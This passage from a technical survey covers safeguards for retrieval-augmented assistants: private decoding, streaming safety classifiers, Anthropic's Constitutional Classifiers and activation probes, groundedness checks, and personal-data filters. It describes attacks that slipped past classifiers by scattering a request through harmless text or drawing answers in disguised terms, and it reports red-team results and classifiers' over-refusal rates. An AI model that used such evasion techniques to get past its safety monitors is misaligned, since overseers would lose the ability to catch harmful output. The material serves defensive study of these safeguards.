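$$\varepsilon=\sum_{t\in\mathcal{P}}\frac{2\alpha C^2}{\sigma_t^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise at token $t$, and $\alpha$ is a parameter of the accounting method, unrelated to the weight in context-aware decoding. With the researchers' settings of $\alpha=10$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the last term is about 1.3. If the noise were ten times $C$, each token would add 0.2 to $\varepsilon$, and 50 tokens would bring it to about 11.3. That permits a factor of $e^{11.3}$, or about 80,000, so even heavy noise gives a weak formal limit over a long answer.

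The reported $\varepsilon$ is not a full guarantee, because it leaves out the tokens with minimal noise, and the system uses the private logits to choose those tokens. Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the figure describes the noise actually added rather than a worst-case limit. The choice of tokens is also debatable. They cite research linking leaks to uncertain tokens, but a model already copying a record is probably confident about each next word. The noise may work mainly by diverting the model before copying starts.

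The researchers used 250 extraction prompts for each of three private collections. The table gives their counts of responses that repeated retrieved text word for word.

| Collection | Model | No defence | Same noise on every token | Privacy-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic (medical) | Pythia-6.9B | 264 | 135 | 127 |
| HealthCareMagic (medical) | Llama-2-7B | 235 | 172 | 168 |
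| iCliniq (medical) | Pythia-6.9B | 152 | 119 | 109 |
| iCliniq (medical) | Llama-2-7B | 305 | 158 | 145 |
| Enron (emails) | Pythia-6.9B | 120 | 116 | 115 |
| Enron (emails) | Llama-2-7B | 253 | 165 | 157 |

Some counts exceed the number of prompts, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for measuring leak rates. The reduction ranges from 52% in the first and fourth rows to 4% for Pythia on the emails. Most of the reduction comes from simply adding noise, since choosing the tokens carefully worked only slightly better than treating them all alike.

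Wang, Huang and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. With the defence, perplexity fell from 10.7 to 9.4 for Llama-2 on HealthCareMagic, probably because the output contained fewer copied fragments. This shows that the text stayed fluent, but not that the medical information was still correct. Strengthening the defence by halving the per-step target privacy parameter from 0.2 to 0.1 cut the leaks from 168 to 49 but raised perplexity to 23. At 0.05, the leaks stopped but the output was unusable.

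### Differential privacy through keywords

A full guarantee has to cover every token, but a vocabulary of 50,000 allows $50{,}000^{10}$ different answers of ten tokens, and enough noise to hide one document among so many possibilities would ruin the text. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoid this by releasing only a few keywords. Their method, DP-KSA, resembles the keyword version of RobustRAG:

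1. The system retrieves 80 documents, and the model answers the question from each one separately.
2. The system counts how many answers contain each word.
3. It uses a randomised rule to choose how many of the top words to release, looking for a large gap between the last word included and the first one left out.
4. A noisy test checks whether this gap exceeds 2. If it does, the system releases the words. If not, it releases none.
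5. The model answers from the question and the released words, without the documents.

One document affects only one of the 80 answers, so it can lower one word's count by 1 and raise another's by 1. If the gap is larger than 2, changing one document can't alter which words have the highest counts. The noise hides whether a particular document decided the test's outcome. The final answer depends on the documents only through this process, so the guarantee covers the whole answer.

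The gains in accuracy are modest. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.2-3B's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 21.7 without retrieval, 22.6 with $\varepsilon=2$ and 25.2 with $\varepsilon=8$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the documents brought little or no benefit because the test usually released too few keywords. The experiments used only 100 questions from each dataset, so a one-point difference means little. Each answer took 81 calls to the model.

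The guarantee also covers only a single query. Privacy losses add up over repeated queries, so ten questions at $\varepsilon=2$ could bring the total to as much as $\varepsilon=20$, and an operator would have to limit the number of queries or accept a weaker guarantee. As Wang, Huang and colleagues describe, Koga and colleagues conserve the privacy budget by using it only for tokens that involve sensitive information.

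DP-KSA works best when many documents contain the same answer, such as a common treatment in dozens of patient records. A detail from one record appears in only one answer out of 80, so it almost certainly never reaches the output. The same protection would hide Alice's leave balance from Alice, because only her file contains it. For her question, the system needs to check permissions at retrieval instead, since showing her a file she may open is not a leak.

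## Checking the answer while it is being written

Neither steering nor document filtering stops every harmful answer, so operators usually check the answer's text as well. Most chat systems make this harder by streaming the answer, showing each word as soon as the model produces it. A classifier that waits for the complete answer has the most context, but the user may read the harmful part before the system can remove it.

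### How long the user waits

An operator can hold back the whole answer until it passes the check, release it sentence by sentence, or judge every token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a guard for the second option that takes 36 milliseconds per check. Their test answers averaged 160 tokens, in 16 pieces of about ten tokens. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for classifiers that judge single tokens. For a model that writes 40 tokens a second, these figures imply the following waits:

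| Choice | Text held back | Wait for the first words |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 160 tokens | 4.04 seconds |
| Release by sentence | About 10 tokens | 0.29 seconds |
| Judge every token | 1 token | About 0.03 seconds |

Pausing the model to check each of an answer's 16 sentences would add 576 milliseconds in total, or 36 milliseconds per check. SentGuard avoids most of this delay by letting the model write the next sentence into a hidden buffer while the guard checks the previous one. At 40 tokens a second, the model takes 250 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so each check finishes before the next sentence does, and only the final check adds time. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, the total delay stayed at 36 milliseconds up to 160 tokens a second and reached 102.5 milliseconds at 320, where the model wrote sentences faster than the guard could check them.

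A classifier built for complete answers is poorly suited to checking an answer while it is being written. If the system resubmits the growing answer every 32 tokens, the classifier processes 40,800 tokens in total for a 1,600-token answer. A token-level classifier processes each token only once, but it has to classify half-finished sentences.

### Where an answer becomes unsafe

Most safety datasets label whole answers. Copying the label "unsafe" to every token would teach a classifier that an opening such as "The" is unsafe, so developers of token-level checks need another source of labels.

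*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team automatically labels the tokens in an answer for safety. Several language models continue each partial answer. A token marks the start of the unsafe part if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or disputed and a large model, given only the text so far, also classifies it as unsafe. All later tokens get the same label. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard learns from these labels to classify each new token.

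StreamGuard, the system that Kavumba and colleagues built, forecasts where the text is heading. It doesn't require the words so far to be unsafe, and its training target is the average harmfulness of the continuations:

$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\left(x,\ y_{\le t}\oplus \tilde y^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{\le t}$ the answer so far, $\tilde y^{(m)}$ one of $M$ continuations, and $O$ a judge's score from 0 to 1. The researchers used 16 continuations, four from each of four models. If the judge scored 12 of them 1 and the rest 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening that announces instructions for a weapon gets a high score because of what usually follows, even though it contains nothing usable yet. Value-filtered decoding estimates a similar quantity from the model's hidden states, whereas StreamGuard needs only the text, so it also works with models available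 only through an API.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, avoid token labels altogether. They start from the version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete texts, on the theory that its hidden states already register harm before the text ends. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features of which only a few are active at once, makes these signals measurable. Each feature $j$ gets the score

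$$s_j=\frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}}+\sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation in unsafe and safe samples. The system typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. At each token it adds up their activations, weighted by $s_j$, and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold.

### A middle label for disputed content

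Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that is unsafe under one policy and acceptable under another. To find examples, the Qwen team trained a strict and a permissive model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe text, and applied the label wherever the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

Most results for these classifiers are F1 scores, which combine the precision $P$ and the detection rate $R$:

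$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The query check in the first section's invented test had 64% precision and an 80% detection rate, which would give it a score of 71. On the prompts in Aegis, a dataset with a strict policy, the largest full-text Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has a more permissive policy, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

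The model's published average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each of seven datasets. In either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing model. An operator can realistically expect the higher figure only with enough labelled examples to find out which mode suits the policy.

### How early the classifiers react, and how often wrongly

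Qwen3Guard is somewhat less accurate when it judges an answer token by token. On English answers, the largest streaming version scored 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the full-text version. To reduce false alarms, the streaming version flags an answer only after two unsafe tokens in a row. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000, with independent errors, it would interrupt about 15% of harmless 160-token answers. The two-token rule would cut that to about 0.02%. Real errors cluster on sensitive words, so the benefit is smaller in practice.

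To test how promptly Qwen3Guard flags unsafe content, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 unsafe answers. In nearly 86% of them, the first token Qwen3Guard flagged was in that sentence. The task was harder when the text included a model's written reasoning, which is long and informal. In a second set of 569 such texts, Qwen3Guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens 66.8% of the time.

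Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 answers to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard. They counted a flag as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence. The false alarms in the table come from a separate set of harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones. All figures are percentages for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
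| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| StreamGuard, trained on the worst continuation | 95.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| StreamGuard, trained on the mildest continuation | 82.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

Forecasting reduced misses without adding false alarms, and the last two rows show that developers can trade misses for false alarms by changing the training target. The forecasts also depend on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the unsafe answers on time when Llama-3-8B alone wrote the continuations, and 85.9% when Qwen2.5-7B did.

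This test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful late, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the examples. The definition of "on time" is also generous, since a system that releases each token as it passes could show most of a harmful sentence and still count as on time. SentGuard's buffer prevents this by withholding each sentence until the guard has approved it.

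Yu and colleagues measured the percentage of unsafe answers that a guard flags within the first two sentences, and the percentage of safe answers that it flags at any point. Qwen3Guard is again the 8-billion-parameter streaming version.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, caught | SentGuard, caught | Qwen3Guard, false alarms | SentGuard, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.6 | 83.5 | 10.8 | 7.9 |
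| Safe-RLHF | 92.0 | 98.3 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| XSTest | 89.7 | 92.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 52.8 | 88.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| StreamSafe | 36.9 | 89.8 | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| Average | 69.6 | 90.5 | 9.3 | 7.4 |

The researchers built StreamSafe themselves and trained SentGuard on other examples from it. Excluding StreamSafe, SentGuard caught 90.7% and Qwen3Guard 77.8%, with similar false-alarm rates of 8.1% and 8.5%. Much of the remaining lead comes from WildGuardTest, where training on partial answers as well as complete ones raised SentGuard's detection from 61.3% to 88.7%. On StreamSafe, replacing the 4-billion-parameter base model with others of 3 to 30 billion made almost no difference. The timing measure counts sentences from the start of the answer, so a guard also scores better if it raises the alarm before anything harmful appears.

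NExT-Guard's reported lead is less secure. Its F1 scores were 90.8 on prompts and 84.3 on answers, compared with 84.4 and 77.0 for the best competing streaming classifiers. But the Qwen3Guard scores used in this comparison are close to those the Qwen team published for loose mode. The team reports that in strict mode, the largest streaming version averages 90.3 on the same three prompt datasets, which removes nearly all of NExT-Guard's advantage on prompts. On answers, the lead comes from Safe-RLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the largest streaming Qwen3Guard scored 61.7. NExT-Guard was behind on BeaverTails, at 81.2 against 84.2. Operators also need to know about false alarms and misses separately, which F1 scores don't show.

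Fang and colleagues examined when guardrails intervened, using 300 answers in which people had marked the first harmful token. NExT-Guard tended to intervene near that token. Qwen3Guard often intervened earlier, which the researchers attribute to it reacting to individual keywords.

### A second check on flagged text

Qwen3Guard reacted too early in that test and too slowly in SentGuard's. Both results can be true, because a classifier that relies on keywords will stop a harmless answer about preventing overdoses and pass a harmful one in innocent language. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports both faults. When GPT-4o answered sensitive but harmless requests, the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard had an over-refusal rate of 28.4%, and the largest 11.4%. When the requests were disguised harmful ones, 17.2% of the attacks succeeded with the smallest version and 24.0% with the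 largest.

FreoStream adds a slower check that runs only after the first one flags a token. A variant of the same small model predicts the gist of the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole answer, and decides whether to flag it too. The system stops the answer only if both checks flag a problem. Together with extra training for the first check, this cut the smallest version's over-refusal rate to 7.2% and its attack success rate to 12.5%. With the extra training alone, the rates were 28.7% and 12.0%, so the second check removed about three-quarters of the over-refusals but let through slightly more attacks.

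The main model continues to write while the second check runs, and that check can produce up to 1,024 tokens. To keep the user from reading suspect text, an operator would have to hold it back until the check finishes, so some harmless answers would pause partway.

### Reading the question together with the answer

Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers generate training examples from a written set of rules, called the constitution. The prototype described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless queries and used a lot of computation. An improved version still added 23% to the model's computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

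That generation used one classifier to check the question and another to check the answer without seeing the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past both. In one, the attacker scatters a request through a longer harmless text. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in disguised terms, so that the answer looks harmless without the question. Such attacks make the model less capable, by varying amounts. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

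The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which first judges the question, then uses it as context to judge the answer as it is written. Disguised terms are easier to recognise next to the request that introduced them. A request scattered in pieces often becomes detectable once the model starts to reassemble them.

To compare the designs, Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 for attacks that worked across eight questions about these weapons. The researchers counted a serious failure when a single attack drew answers to more than five of the questions and each answer was, by their scoring guide, at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table includes two later designs that use less compute.

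| System | Serious failures | Per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 13 in 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

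The exchange classifier's failure rate was about half that of the separate checks, but this comparison is based on very few failures. If the two systems had been equally robust and the 15 failures had fallen at random among their 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check answers, and the two systems protected different Claude models, so access to the question was not the only difference between them.

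Other results support the new design. Four attacks on the separate checks obtained answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The three systems that judge the question and answer together had a combined 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the separate checks, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The later systems also had newer classifiers and partly different test questions, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of judging the question and answer together.

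### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate checks. The third system reduces this with a two-stage cascade like the one OpenAI uses internally. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one.

If the small classifier uses a fraction $c$ of the large one's compute and passes on a fraction $p$ of the traffic to it, the cascade uses $c+p$ times the compute of the large classifier alone. With $c=1/3$ and $p=0.1$, that is 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the newer large classifier alone gave a threefold reduction.

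It had the same rate of serious failures as the exchange classifier. No attack in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions that were nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did find such attacks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### A probe that reuses the model's own activations

Since the first stage dominates the cost, the final system replaces it with a linear probe. As Claude writes each token, the probe multiplies the numbers in the model's hidden states (its activations) by learned weights and adds them up:

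$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}},\qquad z_t=w\cdot\psi_t+b$$

Here $\psi_t$ joins the activations from all layers at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, which Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

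Two adjustments keep the probe from reacting to isolated words. Training averages $z_t$ over 16 tokens, and the live system uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens. The training also solves the labelling problem differently from the other classifiers. Only the whole exchange has a label, and each token's error counts in proportion to

$$\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

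where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. If an exchange had just two tokens, scoring −2 and 3, their weights would be 0.007 and 0.993. The harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer draws a large penalty.

On about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges, the probe was nearly as robust as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also made fairly different mistakes, so a combination worked better than either. In the final system the probe screens everything. If its score passes a threshold, the system calls the Haiku-based classifier and computes

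$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the classifier can override a false alarm from the probe.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that reached that stage. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% additional computation.

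The clear gain is that the new system used much less compute and showed no loss of protection. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the flag rate is not a false-positive rate. The drop from the first generation's 0.38% overstates what the new design contributes, because the researchers' own version of separate checks refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The single serious failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming does not show that the probe improved robustness, since at the cascade's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 failures on average.

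### Why the question can help when documents do not

These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding by She and colleagues that adding retrieved documents made verdicts on answers less reliable, because the two studies changed different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues compared a check on the answer alone with a check on the question and answer. She and colleagues tested classifiers that received the question in both conditions, with the documents added in only one.

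A likely explanation is that the question determines what an answer means, while retrieved passages often only add text on the same subject. "Yes, but use half as much" is harmless after a question about salt and dangerous after one about a nerve agent. Adding five encyclopedia articles would not change whether either answer is harmful, but it could make the classifier less accurate. This is an inference, because neither study tested the same classifier on the answer alone, then with the question added, then with the documents added.

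A classifier sometimes needs the retrieved documents to assess an answer. If a user asks whether the second method in a report would work, and the model replies that it would at a higher temperature, the classifier can't judge the exchange without the report. An operator could check the answer both with and without the documents, as with queries, but this would double the number of classifier calls during streaming.

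Such a choice is possible only for classifiers that receive text. A linear probe uses the activations of the model that writes the answer, and these already reflect every document in the prompt. If the probe was trained on conversations without documents, five retrieved passages could shift its scores and make its threshold unsuitable. StreamGuard has a related weakness because the continuations it was trained on came from models without retrieved documents. Its forecast could be wrong when a retrieved page steers the answer in an unusual direction.

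None of these tests included retrieval. The streaming classifiers' benchmarks use ordinary prompts and answers, and Anthropic's red-teamers attacked a model directly, only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. A flag rate of 0.05% on those subjects can't be used to predict the rate under a policy that also covers fraud, self-harm and colleagues' pay, where harmless conversations are much more similar to prohibited ones.

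## Checking the answer against its sources and for private data

A safety classifier would probably pass an answer that gives Alice the wrong leave balance or tells her Tom's salary. The system has to compare the answer with the retrieved documents to find the wrong balance, and it needs a filter for personal data to catch the salary.

Models often add unsupported statements even when the source is in the prompt. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test in which the firm Vectara checked summaries written by four leading developers' latest models and found hallucination rates from 6.5% to 19.2%.

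### Splitting, matching and judging

A groundedness check first divides the answer into claims, each ideally a single factual statement. It then looks for the passages closest to each claim and judges whether they support it. Suppose the assistant tells Alice: "You can take vacation in half-days. You have eight days left. Unused days carry over to next year." (The example is invented.)

| Claim | Closest passage | Verdict | Repair |
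|---|---|---|---|
| You can take vacation in half-days. | Leave policy: "Staff may take vacation in half-days." | Supported | Keep |
| You have eight days left. | Alice's file: "Vacation remaining: 6 days" | Contradicted | Change eight to six |
| Unused days carry over to next year. | Nothing on the subject | Unsupported | Delete |

The last claim may well be true, but it fails because the usual convention is to judge from the supplied evidence alone (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*). Many checkers give a single yes-or-no verdict, which doesn't separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones. The difference matters for repair because the documents contain the correct value only for the contradicted claim.

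*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested a system of this kind. A rule-based program splits the answer into claims, and a word-matching search finds evidence for each one. The model Qwen-2.5-32B then reads each claim with the whole source and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the source supports it. As with Shieldstral, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Claims that score below 0.5 go to repair. Reading the whole source helps with claims that depend on two passages, such as the claim that Alice can take ten Wednesday afternoons off, which only the policy and the file together support.

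Mistakes in splitting an answer into claims affect every later step. In one answer, the program put an unsupported arrest date and a supported prison term in the same claim. Deleting the claim removed both, whereas a finer split would have kept the prison term.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair unsupported claims, using 916 answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people have marked the unsupported passages. Deletion removes every claim that failed verification. Replacement substitutes the source fragment that shares the most words with the claim, or removes the claim if that fragment is unsuitable. Rewriting uses a smaller model to correct the claim and, if that fails, tries replacement and then deletion. Before accepting new text, the system checks it for numbers, dates and names that are absent from the source, and verifies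 it again.

Three language models then judged the results. The first three rows give the percentage of answers in which each judge found unsupported content.

| | Unchanged | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Judged by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Judged by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Claims kept (%) | 100 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 79.3 |

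All three judges rank the repairs in the same order but differ on how much they help. All three were too strict, since human annotators had found unsupported content in only 80.8% of the unchanged answers. The improvement is largest when Qwen is the judge, possibly because Qwen had also chosen which claims to repair. Deletion may rank first partly because a shorter answer contains fewer claims for a judge to flag.

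Keeping more text does not always make an answer better. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a source sentence about its menu, and the new sentence counted as retained content.

The verifier's main weakness is its number of false alarms. It caught 85.8% of the claims that human annotators had marked unsupported, but it also flagged about 27% of the supported ones, which made up 1,549 of its 2,584 flags. Because each answer contains eight or nine claims, the system edited most answers, including 83.5% of the 176 in which annotators had found no fault.

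A separate detector had selected the 916 answers from a test set of 2,700, which limited the damage. The detector passed 1,581 clean answers, so the repairs changed only about 8% of all the clean ones. It also passed 203 faulty answers, which the system never repaired.

A wrong deletion can mislead the user. If the policy bars half-days during an employee's first three months and the checker removes the sentence saying so, the sources still support the rest of the answer, but a new employee will think they can take half-days. Withholding the answer is safer when the failed claim is the one the user asked about. The assistant could tell Alice that it couldn't confirm her balance and give her a link to her file.

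Repairing an answer by replacement copies text straight from a document, and that text may contain private details that the original answer lacked. The system should therefore check for harm and personal data after the repair, before the user sees any of the affected text.

### The three checks in Granite Guardian

An answer can have full support and still be useless, because the retriever found the wrong documents or the model answered a different question. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Granite Guardian*, describe a family of IBM models that checks for these failures separately:

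- Context relevance is whether the documents fit the question.
- Groundedness is whether the documents support the answer.
- Answer relevance is whether the answer addresses the question.

An earlier, longer report of the same name by Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) gives examples. In one, a user asks in which month the AFL season originally began, and the reply says that it now begins in February. This reply fails on answer relevance, whether or not a document supports it. In another, the source passage says that Jonas Mekas, born on 24 December 1922, first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat* on 16 July 1964. An answer that gives Mekas's date of birth as the date of the screening fails on groundedness. A filter that only looked for names and dates absent from the source would miss this error, because the name and the date both appear in the passage.

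The system should search again if the retrieved documents are irrelevant, repair any claims the documents don't support, and generate a new answer if the first one doesn't address the question.

The model receives the text with a written definition of one risk and answers "Yes" if the risk is present. To get a score, the system adds up the probabilities of all variants of "yes" (the set $U$) and "no" (the set $S$) among the 20 likeliest tokens:

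$$p_{\text{risk}}=\frac{\sum_{u\in U}p(u)}{\sum_{u\in U}p(u)+\sum_{s\in S}p(s)}$$

Here "yes" means a problem, but in the Leiden system of Mulakkayala and colleagues it means support, so an operator who swaps one checker for the other must reverse the threshold.

Padhi and colleagues tested groundedness on nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases from the TRUE benchmark. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen unsupported text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one. The version with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.854 and the one with 2 billion averaged 0.800. MiniCheck, a model with 7 billion parameters trained only for this task, did better, at 0.873. The researchers did not benchmark the two relevance checks.

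### The best detectors of 2026

Developers now usually compare groundedness detectors on LLM-AggreFact. As its creators explain in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, it combines 11 datasets in which each item is a document, a claim and a human label. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a detector keeps and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Random guessing scores 50. Hobbs and Hinson report these results as of 15 November 2026:

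| Detector | Average of 11 datasets | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 87.8 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 90.5 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 87.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 89.0 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 89.2 | 60.2 |

The newest Granite Guardian, version 4.1 from April 2026, scores somewhat lower. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* lists the model's average score as 76.0, or 76.4 when it writes out its reasoning first.

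GauntletScore combines the verdicts of three other models. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it, acknowledge that its narrow lead is not meaningful, since the 95% confidence interval of 78.5 to 80.5 includes every other average in the table. The type of text affects the scores far more than the choice of detector does. All six detectors do well on RAGTruth but only a little better than guessing on ExpertQA.

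Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many supported claims a detector would wrongly reject. RAGTruth's test set has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore flags 90.8% of the unsupported claims (about 1,150) and 15.1% of the supported ones (about 2,280). One of its three component models, used alone, flags about 1,000 unsupported claims and 1,100 supported ones. The full system has higher balanced accuracy, but it rejects about eight more supported claims for each additional unsupported claim it catches. Those extra rejections may be acceptable when the answer is about a drug label, but hardly when it is about vacation.

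Do Rosario and Atef found a similar difference between Jev and GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. The two systems had balanced accuracies of 73.3 and 73.8, too close to rank them, but Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Checking 1,000 claims cost about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra. At nine claims per answer, checking 1,000 answers would cost about $0.43 with Jev and $80 with GPT-6 Astra.

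Results on established benchmarks may not hold for longer documents. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), the ReDeEP detector's F1 score fell from 0.63 on RAGTruth to about 0.53 on a new benchmark, TRIVIA+, where 14% to 22% of the responses came with documents too long for ReDeEP to process. Some errors reflect uncertainty about what counts as support. The best judge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reached 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, a dataset whose human annotators often disagreed about borderline cases.

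### Finding personal data in the answer

A sentence copied from Tom's payslip would pass every groundedness check. Filters for personal data instead look for text that could expose someone, using patterns, name recognisers or language-model judges.

A pattern describes the form of a piece of data, such as 16 digits in groups of four for many payment cards. Matching patterns is fast and gives the same result every time. It misses anything without a fixed form, including names, diagnoses and salaries written out in words, and it can flag an order number as a card number.

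Patterns can also be too literal. A US Social Security number (SSN) has nine digits, in groups of three, two and four. In an example from IBM's documentation for Granite Guardian, a user offers an SSN but types groups of three, four and four digits, which a pattern for the standard form would not match. Granite Guardian, given a one-sentence rule against personal information, flagged the message because the user had called the number an SSN. Its written reasoning did not mention the extra digits.

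Name recognisers are models that label each word in a text as part of the name of a person, place or organisation, or as none of these. They can find a surname that appears on no list, but they are less reliable with nicknames, names unlike those in their training data, and names that are also ordinary words, such as May. They miss descriptions that identify a person without a name, such as "the head of payroll". They also do not distinguish private names from public ones, so masking every name would also remove the name of the contact person for leave requests.

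A language-model judge can apply a written rule and use context, so it could recognise that "the head of payroll earns three thousand a month" discloses someone's pay. It takes more compute than pattern matching and is less predictable. IBM advises operators to test custom rules, and has trained and tested its Granite Guardian model only on English text.

All three kinds of filter have trouble with details that are harmless one by one but identify a person together. Suppose an answer mentions that someone on the payroll team in Leeds, who returned from parental leave in March, is being treated for depression. In an invented company of 2,000 people, 3% work in Leeds, a fifth of those are on the payroll team, and one in twelve of that team returned in March:

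$$2{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{12} = 1$$

A sentence in an answer might mention a person's city and diagnosis without naming them, but still give enough detail for any colleague to identify them. A pattern filter would find nothing, and a name recogniser would find only the city. A judge might flag the diagnosis, but if the sentence described something less obviously sensitive, such as a poor appraisal, the judge would need data on how many people fit the description.

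An operator with a staff database could count how many people match the details in an answer and withhold those details if fewer than, say, five do. This check does not account for what readers already know or can learn by combining answers. If the assistant gives a team's size and average pay before and after one person joins, a reader can calculate the newcomer's salary, provided nobody else's has changed.

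The filter also needs the user's identity. If Alice asks for her own leave balance, the answer is personal data, but masking it would leave her question unanswered. The system can avoid this by recording whose file each detail came from and checking whether that person is the user.

### A supported answer can still do harm

Groundedness measures whether an answer agrees with the retrieved documents, so an answer can score well while repeating their errors or harmful content. If a document explains how to make a poison, an answer that repeats the method accurately scores higher than one that gets it wrong. Harmful answers can also come from ordinary documents, as the tests with Wikipedia showed, so the system still needs a safety classifier to catch them.

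When a source is false, the check can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. Suppose the only page retrieved is the planted one about half-days, but the model's output still contains the true rule. The verifier will find that the page contradicts the claim, and the repair step may replace the claim with the planted sentence.

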